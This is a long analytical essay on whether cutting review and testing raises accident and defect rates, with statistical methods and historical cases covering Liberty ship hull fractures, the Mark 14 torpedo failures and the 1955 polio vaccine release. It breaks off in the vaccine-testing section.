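# Does Removing Review Raise the Accident Rate? Evidence from Wartime and Crisis Reforms, and What It Means for AI in Safety-Critical Use

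## What review does, and how to tell whether cutting it causes accidents

Review is a check by someone other than the designer, usually required before a new aircraft, vaccine or weapon reaches its users. Governments that want a technology quickly have often cut review during wars, epidemics and procurement reforms, and officials have long disagreed about the effects. Some say review delays useful technology and people die waiting for it. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then the chief US road-safety regulator, asked how many lives the country might lose by waiting for perfect driverless cars, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, listed test and evaluation among the barriers to military AI that the Pentagon was "blowing up", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to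 Efficient AI Development*. Others say review prevents failures and accidents. Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon procurement official, traced the poor reliability of many American weapons to reforms of the mid-1990s that cut standards, oversight and staff, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015).

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "review," which covers several different jobs, or review functions. A function is load-bearing if removing it raises the rate of accidents or dangerous defects, and drag if it takes time without lowering that rate.

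### The jobs inside review

| Review function | Who usually does it | What fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Design inspection | Engineers from outside the design team, who read drawings, calculations or code | A fault visible on paper, such as a part too weak for its load |
| Developmental testing | The manufacturer, then the customer's test staff, while the design can still change | Parts or whole systems that miss their design requirements |
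| Operational testing | Ordinary users and maintainers, under a test organisation separate from the developer | Failures that appear only in realistic use, such as controls that confuse a tired crew |
| Acceptance testing | The customer's inspectors or a government laboratory, for each batch or version | A bad batch from a sound design |
| Approval of changes | An engineer or board with authority over the design | A modification that undoes something earlier tests had established |
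| Security and legal sign-off | Security officials and lawyers | Openings for an attacker; uses that the law forbids |
| Safety case | The developer or operator writes the argument, and a regulator or outside assessor challenges it | Hazards that nobody has analysed; claims of safety without evidence |
| Surveillance after release | Manufacturers and regulators, from the reports of users | Harms too rare or too slow for any test to show |

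American military procurement shows the division of labour clearly, because written rules assign each test to an office. The manufacturer tests components first and the whole system later, then hands prototypes to the government for developmental testing, which often takes several years. According to the Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, this stage is meant to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements. The National Research Council panel noted that testers generally follow a script, so the operators know what is coming, and that those operators are seldom typical users. Operational testing puts typical crews and maintainers into conditions as realistic as safety allows, but it generally lasts only a few months, which is too short to expose many reliability faults. A substantial share of weapons prove much less reliable in operational tests than in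 developmental tests. Neither test is therefore much of a substitute for the other.

It also matters who runs a test. According to the National Academies, the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the armed services in 1971 to hand operational tests to commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users, and Congress created a director of operational testing in 1983. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89 Test and Evaluation* (2020), that director approves the operational test plans of major programmes in writing before testing begins, and reports to Congress before a programme may go beyond a low initial rate of production. Independent testing here means testing by a body that neither built the product nor is responsible for delivering it on time. Such a body has less reason than a programme manager with a deadline to interpret an ambiguous result favourably.

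A test prevents nothing, however, unless somebody acts on the result. The director's office summarised 52 evaluations of weapon systems from 2006 to 2011. Half of the systems missed their reliability threshold, the testers judged 30 percent unsuitable for use in the field, and the Pentagon cancelled none of them. Programmes may have repaired some of the faults afterwards, so the lack of cancellations does not show that the tests were useless. But it does show how a sound test can cause delay without improving safety. If officials buy the product whatever the testers find, removing the test will not change the accident rate.

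Review can be sped up without removing any of it. A waiver gives permission to skip a requirement, so whatever that requirement did for safety is lost. Overlapping means running steps such as testing and production at the same time without dropping any. The Pentagon's 2020 instruction encourages something close to this. Developmental and operational testers plan together and share data, but the initial operational test is still required before full production. This kind of reform can save months with no loss of safety. If a late test finds a fault, the factory may have to rebuild finished items, but that is more a financial loss than a danger to people.

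### Accidents, defects and exposure

Walsh (2026), in *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High*, reported that the US Navy had 16 Class A aviation mishaps (the most serious grade of accident) in fiscal year 2026, the most since 2014. This count means little without knowing how much the Navy flew. The accident rate divides accidents by exposure, which is measured in flight hours for aircraft, miles driven for cars, and patients treated for medicines.

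Accident counts and accident rates can rank two services in opposite orders. In fiscal 2025 the Navy had 12 Class A aviation mishaps and the Marine Corps had 5, but the Navy's rate was lower, at 1.60 per 100,000 flight hours compared with 2.34 for the Marines, according to the Naval Safety Command (2026). Those figures imply that the Navy flew about 750,000 hours and the Marines about 214,000.

Some records contain no exposure data. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects as they notice them, and nobody knows what share of cases goes unreported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance for medicines therefore advises against using such reports to state how common a side effect is.

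The defect rate, by contrast, is the share of delivered items that fail to work as required, whether or not anyone is hurt. Defects are more common than accidents, so a change in their rate shows up sooner, but many defects never injure anybody. Kendall's complaint about the 1990s was about reliability, so it is evidence about defects and only indirectly about accidents.

### Four traps in a before-and-after comparison

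If accidents rise the year after a government drops a check, the cut may not be the cause, because the technology has usually changed as well. Governments cut review because they want something new, and new machines tend to fail more often than familiar ones, whoever inspects them. What counts as an accident can also change. Flying magazine reported that naval mishaps more than doubled between fiscal 2019 and 2021, while the overall rate stayed close to its ten-year average. Part of the explanation was that aircraft components had become more expensive, which pushed more incidents over the $2.5 million damage threshold for Class A. The best way to isolate the effect of the cut is to compare the product with a similarly new one that kept its review over the same years.

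Exposure often rises when review is cut, since the purpose of the cut is to get more of the product into use. A fleet that flies three times as many hours will have about three times as many accidents even if safety hasn't changed. Dividing by hours only partly corrects for this, because an hour of combat is more dangerous than an hour of training. The rate also depends on which losses are officially counted as accidents. In late May 2026 the US Air Force had its lowest accident rate of the decade, according to preliminary figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026), although it had already lost 14 aircraft that year, partly because of the war in Iran.

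A third trap works in the opposite direction and makes a harmful cut look harmless. A reform that reduces testing will tend to lower the number of recorded defects, because testers find fewer when they look less. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" in a medical trial to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Weapons tests have the same problem, since a system can look reliable in a scripted trial and much less so with ordinary crews. A fall in defects found before delivery is therefore weak evidence of success. Failures during use are a better measure, provided that somebody still records them.

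People remember rushed products that killed their users, but seldom rushed products that worked or slowly developed ones that passed every check and still failed. A list of famous disasters is useful for showing how a missing check led to a death, but it cannot give the rate at which rushed products fail because it leaves out the successes. Estimating that rate requires starting with all the products that skipped a given check and tracking what happened to them.

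### How much chance alone can do

Even a comparison free of these faults may prove little if accidents are rare. At a baseline of 1 accident per 100,000 hours, which is almost exactly the Navy's ten-year average for flight mishaps in crewed aircraft, the expected number over 300,000 hours is 3. If accidents are independent, the probability of exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution, e⁻³ × 3ᵏ / k!. The probabilities for 0 to 5 accidents are about 5, 15, 22, 22, 17 and 10 percent. Before rounding, they total about 92 percent, which leaves about 8 percent for 6 or more. So a fleet whose safety has not changed has about a one in twelve chance of at least double the expected number of accidents.

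The reverse error, missing a real increase, is even more likely. Statisticians usually call a rise significant when chance would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time, which here takes 7 accidents. If cutting review doubled the true rate, so that the expected number was 6, the fleet would have 7 or more accidents only about 39 percent of the time. In the other 61 percent, an analyst would report no significant change even though the danger had doubled. Ten times the exposure would solve this problem, since chance would produce 60 or more accidents against an expected 30 only roughly once in a million times, but a small fleet may never fly that much.

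Real accident figures swing this way. The Navy had 5 crewed flight mishaps in fiscal 2019 and 11 in 2025, with a ten-year average of 8.2. If the risk stayed constant at that average, 11 or more mishaps would occur in about one year out of five. The Associated Press's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reported that the rate of severe aircraft accidents across all the US services was 55 percent higher in fiscal 2024 than four years earlier. In 2025 the total fell to its lowest since 2021. The Naval Safety Command publishes Poisson limits around its own rates. It treats a rate outside them as a sign of probable change, which it cannot confirm until the year ends.

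A similar calculation applies when no failures have occurred. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the record. For n above 30 the answer is close to 3/n, so the calculation is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons who reported operations without serious complications. Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major vascular injury. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

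Cutting a test from 300 trials to 30 leaves the product unchanged, but a test without failures then rules out only failure rates above about 10 percent, rather than 1 percent. A product that fails one time in twenty would get through 30 trials without a failure about a fifth of the time, and would almost never get through 300. Whether a shorter test leads to accidents therefore depends on how many bad products are submitted for testing. For very rare harms, no feasible test is long enough. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* concluded that test driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe. To demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95 percent confidence, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The rule of three gives the same figure.

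### The victims of delay

Delay also harms people, and its victims are harder to count. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes this problem at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. The public blames the agency when it approves a harmful drug, but when it delays a good one, no record links the decision to the deaths of patients who went without the drug. An agency in that position may demand more evidence than patients would want.

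How much evidence a review should require depends on how much people suffer while they wait. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance of passing a drug that does not work. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) looked for the threshold that would minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones, weighting each mistake with data on the burden of disease. The best threshold was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which then had no effective treatment. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the conventional 2.5 percent was too lenient. This result supports matching the strictness of review to the illness, but not loosening it everywhere.

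A reformer therefore has to weigh the harm that earlier use prevents against the harm that extra defects cause. Suppose a reform brings a product into use t years sooner, the product prevents B deaths a year, and the missing check adds D deaths a year for the m years it takes to find and correct the defect. The reform saves lives on balance if B × t is greater than D × m. For example, a product that prevents 200 deaths a year and arrives six months early saves 100 people. If its extra defects kill 20 people a year, the gain is gone after five years. The result depends heavily on m, which in turn depends on surveillance after release, so a government that cuts both testing and surveillance is likely to raise both D and m.

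The best-known calculation of this sort concerns driverless cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, modelled 500 possible futures. In one, cars only 10 percent safer than the average human driver went on sale in 2020, improved with use, and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators held the cars back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, and they saved 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every scenario. Kalra added that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and that the right moment probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company and said this had no influence on the work.) The case for early release also assumes that the first cars really are safer than human drivers, and RAND acknowledged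 that there was no accepted way to establish this.

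## American production in the Second World War: Liberty ships and the Mark 14 torpedo

The United States entered the Second World War short of merchant ships, and its shipyards overcame the shortage by building very fast and tolerating some cracked hulls. American submarines carried the Mark 14 torpedo, which the Navy had never fired with a live warhead at a real target. The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons office, had been working on the torpedo since the 1920s, but the weapon still failed often in combat. Cargo ships and torpedoes are too different for a controlled comparison, but the two cases help separate the harm done by haste from the harm done by unrealistic tests.

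### Building ships in weeks

The number of American shipyards able to build oceangoing vessels rose from ten in 1937 to forty by the end of 1941, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress* (1945). The Commission ran the emergency shipbuilding programme, whose centrepiece was the Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel built to one standard design. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of them in four years, according to the economist Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997).

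A yard's output depends mainly on how many slipways it has and how long each hull occupies one. Shipbuilders had traditionally riveted most of the hull together piece by piece on the slipway. The Liberty yards instead built large sections in workshops, some weighing 45 tons, and cranes lifted them into place for joining. About 80 percent of the steel was in sections before work on the slipway began, according to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* (2021). Welding suited this method. It also made the hull lighter, and people who had never built a ship could learn it faster than riveting.

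The California Shipbuilding Corporation in Los Angeles, known as Calship, took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labour to build its first ship. Its last Liberty ship, delivered in May 1944, took 48 days and about 475,000 hours. American yards delivered an average of 3.4 Liberty ships a day in 1943, and from December 1942 the Allies were gaining ships faster than they lost them.

Welding on this scale was new for merchant ships. The Navy had introduced it gradually from the early 1920s without a disastrous failure, and still riveted selected joints of its largest warships. Before 1936, commercial builders had used welding almost entirely for small ships and barges. When the emergency came, the classification societies (private bodies that set and check standards for ship construction) and the government's marine inspection bureau judged this experience enough to justify welding large cargo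 ships.

### Cracked hulls

On 16 January 1943 the tanker Schenectady, one day old, broke almost in half in calm water at its dock in Portland, Oregon. By then ten other ships had suffered fractures that sank or endangered them, but this was the first to do so in full view of a city, and the newspapers reported it. At the end of March a sister ship, the Esso Manhattan, broke in two at the entrance to New York harbour. TWI, a welding research organisation, describes the seas as very moderate.

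On 20 April the Secretary of the Navy convened a board of investigation. Its four members were the Coast Guard's chief engineer, the head of the Navy's Bureau of Ships, the vice chairman of the Maritime Commission and the chief surveyor of the American Bureau of Shipping, the classification society that coordinated safety inspections. The Maritime Commission had ordered the ships and the American Bureau of Shipping had inspected them, so the board was not independent in the sense defined earlier. It nevertheless criticised both the yards and the supply of inspectors in its interim report, which the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1944) printed in full.

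Published counts of the damage differ because they cover different ships at different dates. The interim report covered large welded merchant ships of all types. Time magazine's figures, taken from Senate hearings in early 1944, covered only Liberty ships, and Thompson followed the Liberty ships into 1946. Cushing (2016) cites the board's final report for totals for the whole wartime fleet, as do *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* and a lecture, *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)*.

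| Count | Ships covered | Any fracture | Serious fracture | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, to February 1944 | 1,917 Liberty ships | not given | 62 (3.2%) | not given |
| U.S. Coast Guard, to April 1944 | 2,993 welded merchant ships | 432 (14.4%) | 95 (3.2%) | 6 |
| Thompson, to 1946 | 2,580 Liberty ships | 394 (15.3%) | 103 (4.0%) | not given |
| Cushing and *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures*, final report | 4,694 welded merchant ships | 970 (20.7%) | 25 with a complete break across the deck or bottom | 8 |

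Between one ship in seven and one in five developed some fracture, but only about one in 590 sank because of it. Structural failures killed 26 people. How much wartime construction contributed to the cracking is harder to determine, because the interim report gave no fracture rate for riveted ships at sea. Joseph Curran, president of the National Maritime Union and usually a harsh critic of American shipping, told the Senate that ships built by master craftsmen in peacetime had fractured too.

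### Why the hulls cracked

The board recalculated the dimensions of the ships' structural parts and found that they exceeded international standards, and nearly all the steel met its specification. The cracks started at notches, which are sharp corners or flaws where stress concentrates, such as the square corner of a deck opening or a gap in a weld. Good steel stretches slightly at a notch, and the crack stops. Some of the wartime steel turned brittle in the cold, and a crack that started in it could run a long way in an instant.

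Welding also let cracks spread farther. In a riveted hull each plate is a separate piece of metal, so a crack often stops at the plate's edge, whereas a welded hull is continuous. In February 1943 the ore carrier Belle Isle split across the deck and partway down its sides, where the riveted seams stopped the break.

The final report blamed the combination of notches and brittle steel, and rejected the early suspicion that stresses left in the hull as welds cooled were the cause. It added that existing specifications could not screen out steel that was brittle at ships' operating temperatures. The mills had been testing their steel, but for other properties.

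Operating conditions contributed as well. Of the 20 ships with the worst fractures by April 1944, 15 had been in heavy seas and 16 were sailing in ballast, without cargo. The war sent many ships through colder and rougher waters than peacetime trade did, so a raw count of fractures reflects both construction and exposure. Welding and mass production were not enough by themselves to cause the problem, since the Navy's small landing craft and destroyer escorts were welded and mass-produced and performed very well.

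### Inspection at speed

Inspection continued throughout the programme, but inspectors accepted more imperfect work. Early in 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping wrote to its inspectors and the yards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than "the high measure of perfection required for full durability". Production officials at the Maritime Commission discussed the letter without objecting. The letter was looser than a waiver because it named no requirement that a yard could skip and left each inspector to decide how much imperfection to accept.

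The board also found the number of competent supervisors, inspectors and workers quite inadequate, and in June 1944 it still saw no appreciable improvement. The yards were growing, workers kept leaving and the armed forces were drafting others, which largely cancelled out the training programmes. Early in the war, the yards generally ignored the engineers' planned sequences for assembling and welding a hull wherever these slowed production.

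Bonuses for fast work made matters worse, as some welders filled a joint with loose metal and ran a thin weld over the top. In April 1943 the Federal Bureau of Investigation arrested seven former welders from the Bethlehem yards who admitted doing faulty work to earn more. Only an X-ray could reveal the bad welds, according to the newspaper report *Defective Welding* (Papers Past, 1943). At Calship, a senior official of the War Production Board found that some unskilled welders had sent skilled friends or relatives to take their qualifying tests.

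### Thompson's estimate of the cost of speed

Thompson suspected that shipyards built Liberty ships faster partly by letting quality fall. Economists had long treated the speed-up as a textbook case of learning by doing, in which workers get faster with practice. He used files in the National Archives to compile the labour hours, construction dates, and any fractures or war damage for each of the 306 standard Liberty ships built at Calship. He measured quality by whether a ship had a recorded fracture by 2 February 1946. Sixty-three did, and 19 of those had fractures serious enough to sink or endanger the ship.

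Thompson then fitted a probit model, which turns a weighted sum of a ship's characteristics into a probability. With his published coefficients it reads:

P(fracture) = Φ(1.25 − 5.18L + 0.46S − 0.70D − 0.18T)

Here L is direct labour in millions of hours and S is years of war service. D is 1 for ships begun in May 1943 or later, after the main design changes, and 0 for earlier ones. T is the time since the yard's first keel, in hundreds of days, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a ship begun in mid-January 1943 that served for 2.5 years, the chance of a fracture was about 10 percent if it took 500,000 hours of direct labour and about 31 percent if it took 350,000.

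Over Calship's full range of labour hours per ship, from 1.25 million down to 350,000, the predicted risk of fracture for ships begun before May 1943 rose from nearly zero to almost a third. The coefficient on labour is almost three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A second model, based on how long each ship lasted before its first fracture, gave similar results.

The correlation is solid, but it is weaker evidence that hurry caused the cracks. Labour hours fell largely because the yard had bought better equipment, including automatic welding machines, which weakened some critical joints in late 1942. Some of the apparent effect of haste may therefore be due to the new welding technique. The model does not account for a ship's route, its ballast or the number of inspectors. It also pools minor fractures with serious ones and covers a single yard. Surveyors probably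 looked harder for cracks after the Schenectady broke, which would raise the recorded rate for later ships. Thompson's article in the *Journal of Political Economy* (2001) concludes modestly that part of the measured rise in productivity came at the expense of quality.

That part was small. Thompson assumed that a serious fracture required 150,000 hours of repair work and took a ship out of service for two months, and that a lesser one required 50,000 hours and took it out for one month. On those figures, the average Calship fracture was equivalent to losing roughly 100,000 hours of work. In the example above, saving 150,000 hours raised the risk of a fracture by 21 percentage points, for an expected loss of about 21,000 hours. This estimate leaves out the crews' lives and relies on repair figures that Thompson admitted were guesses, but the losses would have to be several times larger to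 outweigh the hours saved. Many of the ships also outlasted expectations. According to the American Bureau of Shipping's *Workhorse of the Fleet*, planners had thought a Liberty ship might make one trip, but the type went on carrying cargo for more than ten years after the war.

The yards began correcting the design within months of the Schenectady's failure, without stopping production. New ships had fewer square corners and other abrupt changes of shape. Officials ordered four riveted joints along the deck of the Liberty ships, to stop any crack that crossed them, and issued instructions for distributing ballast better. Thompson estimated that for a ship built with 350,000 hours of direct labour, the changes of spring 1943 cut the chance of a fracture from about a third to about a tenth. Yards were also improving their welding in those months, so the estimate probably credits the new design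 with some of that gain. The board thought it too early to judge in June 1944, but by its final report it had concluded that the combined measures had curbed the fractures.

### How the Mark 14 passed its tests

The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, ran extensive trials of the Mark 14 design, and every torpedo sent to the fleet came with a log of its own trial runs. But the station had held a monopoly on developing and producing torpedoes since 1923, and the Bureau of Ordnance also relied on it to check them. Few outside engineers ever examined the work.

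Much of what the trials left out was due to cost. A torpedo cost about $10,000 in the 1930s, about as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine. Crews therefore fired practice torpedoes with liquid-filled heads that emptied at the end of the run, so that the torpedoes floated and could be recovered. They set the torpedoes to pass beneath the target ship to avoid damaging either. According to Cox's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (2017), an upward-looking camera replaced the exploder, and testers counted a pass under the hull as a success. Secrecy added to the problem, since the Navy kept some details of the exploder from the submariners who were to use it.

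### Running too deep

A torpedo holds its depth by measuring water pressure. The Mark 14's designers had put its sensing port near the tail, where water flowing past a moving torpedo presses less than still water would. The mechanism therefore registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. The effect grows with the square of speed. At 45 knots the pressure of the flow at the nose equals that of 88 feet of seawater, according to a history published by the Naval Submarine League, so a shortfall of about a ninth of that near the tail would send a torpedo 10 feet too deep. The Bureau had also enlarged the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds without making the practice heads equally heavy, which hid the live torpedo's further tendency to sink.

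Newport missed the error because its depth recorder sat in another low-pressure spot, where the reading was wrong by almost the same amount. The error appeared only in motion, so the recorder read correctly when lowered into still water. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which measured their depth directly, but it discounted the nets when they disagreed with the recorders. The Navy had a warning in 1938, when a destroyer command in California found that half its torpedoes malfunctioned and that many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance, according to ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official wartime history.

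Newport's own tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran 4 feet too deep, but the Bureau did not tell the submarine command in the Pacific until 30 March 1942. By then crews were reporting repeated failures, such as on 24 December 1941, when the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets without a hit. The Bureau at first blamed the submarine captains, and the Navy removed several from command.

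In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, had a fishing net strung across a bay in Western Australia. The submarine Skipjack fired three torpedoes through it. Two set for 10 feet made holes at 25 and 18 feet, and one set for the surface passed through at 11 feet, according to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*. The average error was about 11 feet. The Bureau questioned the procedure and conceded only after Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's senior officer, intervened. On 1 August it told the fleet that the torpedo ran 10 feet too deep. Before Lockwood's test, Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production at the time.

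### Exploding too early, or not at all

The Mark 14's magnetic exploder was meant to let a single torpedo sink a warship. The torpedo would pass under the ship rather than strike its armoured side, sense the ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field and explode below the keel, breaking the ship's back. The Bureau ordered the work in June 1922, and Newport held the first live tests on 26 May 1926, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Newport fired two torpedoes at an old submarine. One ran underneath without exploding and the other sank the target, according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*. One success in two trials is consistent with almost any failure rate, but the Navy did no more live tests of the exploder before the war.

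The torpedo's magnetic exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. Those changes are sharpest where the earth's field points steeply downward, as it does at Newport, and weaker near the equator, where much of the submarine war took place. An exploder that worked in Rhode Island could therefore malfunction in the tropics. Once the depth error was corrected, more torpedoes reached their targets and premature explosions became easier to notice. On 9 April 1943 the submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven exploded early, and the attack did only light damage to one ship.

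Many captains had already asked to switch the magnetic feature off, and the Navy had refused. Some switched it off anyway once out of sight of land, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Pacific Fleet's commander, ordered it disabled on 24 June 1943, partly because decoded Japanese messages confirmed the premature explosions. The submarines based in Australia kept using it until December. The exploder probably worked some of the time, since the Naval Submarine League's history credits it with some of the ships sunk in those months, perhaps a large share.

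The remaining fault was in the contact exploder, which was supposed to fire when the torpedo hit a hull. It had worked well in an older torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots. The Mark 14 ran at 46.3 knots, and because the force of impact rises with the square of speed, a head-on hit was almost twice as forceful. The impact bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism, which then missed the caps it was meant to strike. Glancing hits were gentler and set off the exploder more often, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese oil tanker. Thirteen hit and only two exploded, according to Pacific Wrecks (1943).

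Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, had crews fire torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii. They took apart one that failed to explode and found the bent pins. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made lighter firing parts from aluminium alloy, which fixed the problem by September 1943, 21 months after the United States entered the war. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, attributed the delay partly to each fault hiding the next. When a torpedo ran too deep, its contact exploder was never tested, and a premature explosion looked much like a hit.

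Mistaken claims of sinkings also made the torpedoes look more effective than they were. In 1942 American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes, and their crews claimed 211 ships sunk, according to Defense Media Network. Japanese records examined after the war reduced the number to 109, or one ship for every 13 torpedoes rather than the claimed one for every 7. Surveillance after release requires reports of harm from the field. The Navy had such reports, but many were wrong, and the Bureau distrusted many of the accurate ones.

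A few live shots before the war would have exposed the contact fault. If square hits failed as often as they did for Tinosa, the chance of two test shots both exploding was about 2 percent. Even if only half failed, the chance of five exploding in a row was about 3 percent. At $10,000 each, five shots would have cost $50,000, while the 800 torpedoes fired before the net test cost about $8 million.

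### Haste and realism

Speed also caused problems in torpedo production. When a new plant at Forest Park, Illinois, began making the Mark 15, the destroyers' torpedo, cadmium was scarce, so the plant coated some internal parts with zinc. The zinc corroded and clogged the water strainers, engines failed, and the Bureau had to recall torpedoes and replate the parts. The change of material had seemed harmless and had not gone through the kind of trial that would have caught the problem.

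The Navy's Mark 13 aerial torpedo shows how an untested safety rule can do harm. To protect the weapon, the Navy limited how fast and how high aircraft could fly when dropping it, which made the slow torpedo bombers easier to shoot down. Tests after the Battle of Midway in June 1942 showed that a low, slow drop made the torpedo hit the water at a flatter angle and damaged it more, so the rule had also made the weapon less reliable.

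Japan's navy worked on the Type 93 torpedo from the early 1920s until 1935, tested it extensively with live warheads against real ships, and entered the war with a reliable weapon. Germany's torpedoes had nearly the same three faults as the Mark 14, and its navy court-martialled four senior officers over them. The American and Japanese torpedoes both spent years in development, so the length of review cannot explain the difference between them. The American programme lacked the realistic tests that the Japanese one had. Repeated approvals at Newport did not prevent defects, because none of the trials resembled an attack.

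Defects in Liberty ships rose as the yards worked faster, when inspectors were scarce and were allowed to pass imperfect work. Defects fell once engineers changed the design and the yards improved their welding, in a year when the country still delivered more than three Liberty ships a day. Thompson's data cannot show how many of the early cracks a full staff of inspectors would have caught, and no inspector could have rejected brittle steel that met its specification.

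## The polio vaccine of 1955: licensed in hours, then recalled

In April 1955 American children began receiving a new polio vaccine, and within two weeks some were paralysed. One manufacturer had sold vaccine that still contained live virus. This case comes closer to a controlled comparison than the wartime ships and torpedoes, because several firms made the same product under the same rules, and an experimental version had gone through stricter testing in a large trial a year earlier.

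Polio paralysed between 13,000 and 20,000 American children a year in the early 1950s, according to Georgia Bio's *Covid-19 vaccine safety and the public trust*. Jonas Salk of the University of Pittsburgh made his vaccine from poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. He used killed virus to simplify testing and reach the public quickly, according to the American Association of Immunologists' *Polio Vaccine* (2026).

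### Three laboratories in 1954

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity, ran the 1954 field trial with vaccine that commercial firms made under contract. It agreed not to use any batch until three laboratories had tested it for live virus: the manufacturer's, Salk's, and the Laboratory of Biologics Control, the government office that regulated vaccines. An advisory committee then had to approve the vaccine, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955).

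Of the first six lots, two failed at the government laboratory and two more failed the manufacturers' tests. The committee postponed the trial for four weeks while the laboratories tested more lots and Salk finished a study of about 7,500 children. The new results were all negative. To reduce variation, the Foundation then used vaccine only from the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, although lots from Cutter, Wyeth and Pitman-Moore had also passed. More than 400,000 children received the vaccine. Time counted 71 later cases of paralytic polio among them and attributed none to the vaccine.

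### Release on paper in 1955

On 12 April 1955 the epidemiologist Thomas Francis announced that the trial had succeeded. The same day, government consultants recommended licensing, and the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare licensed six firms within hours. Officials could move this fast because firms had been submitting records and samples since January, before the trial results were announced. The Laboratory had 40 sets of records by the day of the announcement.

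The more important change was in how the Laboratory cleared lots. It had tested every lot during the trial, but now it released most of them after reading the manufacturer's record of production and testing. It finished its own cell-culture tests on only about half of the lots before release, and monkey tests on six. This required no waiver, because regulators released most commercial vaccines and serums by reviewing such records. The triple testing of 1954 had been a special arrangement for an experimental product, and it ended with the trial.

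The records also left out any lots a firm had discarded, so an official could not tell a firm that always made clean vaccine from one that often failed. By 27 April the Laboratory had released 40 lots containing 10.5 million cubic centimetres (cc) of vaccine, or 10.5 million doses of 1 cc each.

### Why live virus was hard to find

To make the vaccine, a firm grew poliovirus in monkey kidney cells, filtered the fluid and kept it warm with formaldehyde for at least six days. At the start, half a cc of the fluid could infect a cell culture even when diluted a millionfold. After two or three days, half a cc of undiluted fluid infected only about half the cultures. Beyond that point, testing small samples could no longer show how much virus remained.

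Salk found that the logarithm of infectivity fell in a straight line during the measurable period, and he assumed that the line continued. On that assumption, if infectivity fell from a million to one in two and a half days, there would be one infectious dose in 125 million cc by day six. In 1956 the government statisticians Cornfield, Halperin and Moore explained in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine* how this assumption could fail. If specks of tissue shielded a tiny fraction of the virus from the formaldehyde, the early measurements would look the same, but contamination would level off at one infectious dose in 50 cc, however long the treatment lasted.

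Factory data supported their concern. One manufacturer made 104 batches of single-strain vaccine (the finished product combined three strains), and 12 still tested positive for live virus when the treatment should have been complete. Early measurements for those 12 looked no different from those for 17 batches that passed. According to Offit in *Companies Courts and Cutter Case*, Salk later concluded that poor filtration had left cell debris in Cutter's vaccine and that this debris protected the virus.

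Safety therefore depended on testing the treated vaccine. If a lot contains m live particles per cc, scattered at random, and a tester examines v cc, the chance that the sample contains no particles and the lot passes is e^(−mv). With 5 particles per 1,000 cc and a sample of 500 cc, this is e^(−2.5), or about 8 percent. A lot of 100,000 doses at that concentration would give live virus to about 500 children. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

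| Share of doses with live virus | Chance of passing a 50 cc test | 500 cc test | 2,500 cc test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 78% | 8% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 98% | 78% | 29% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |

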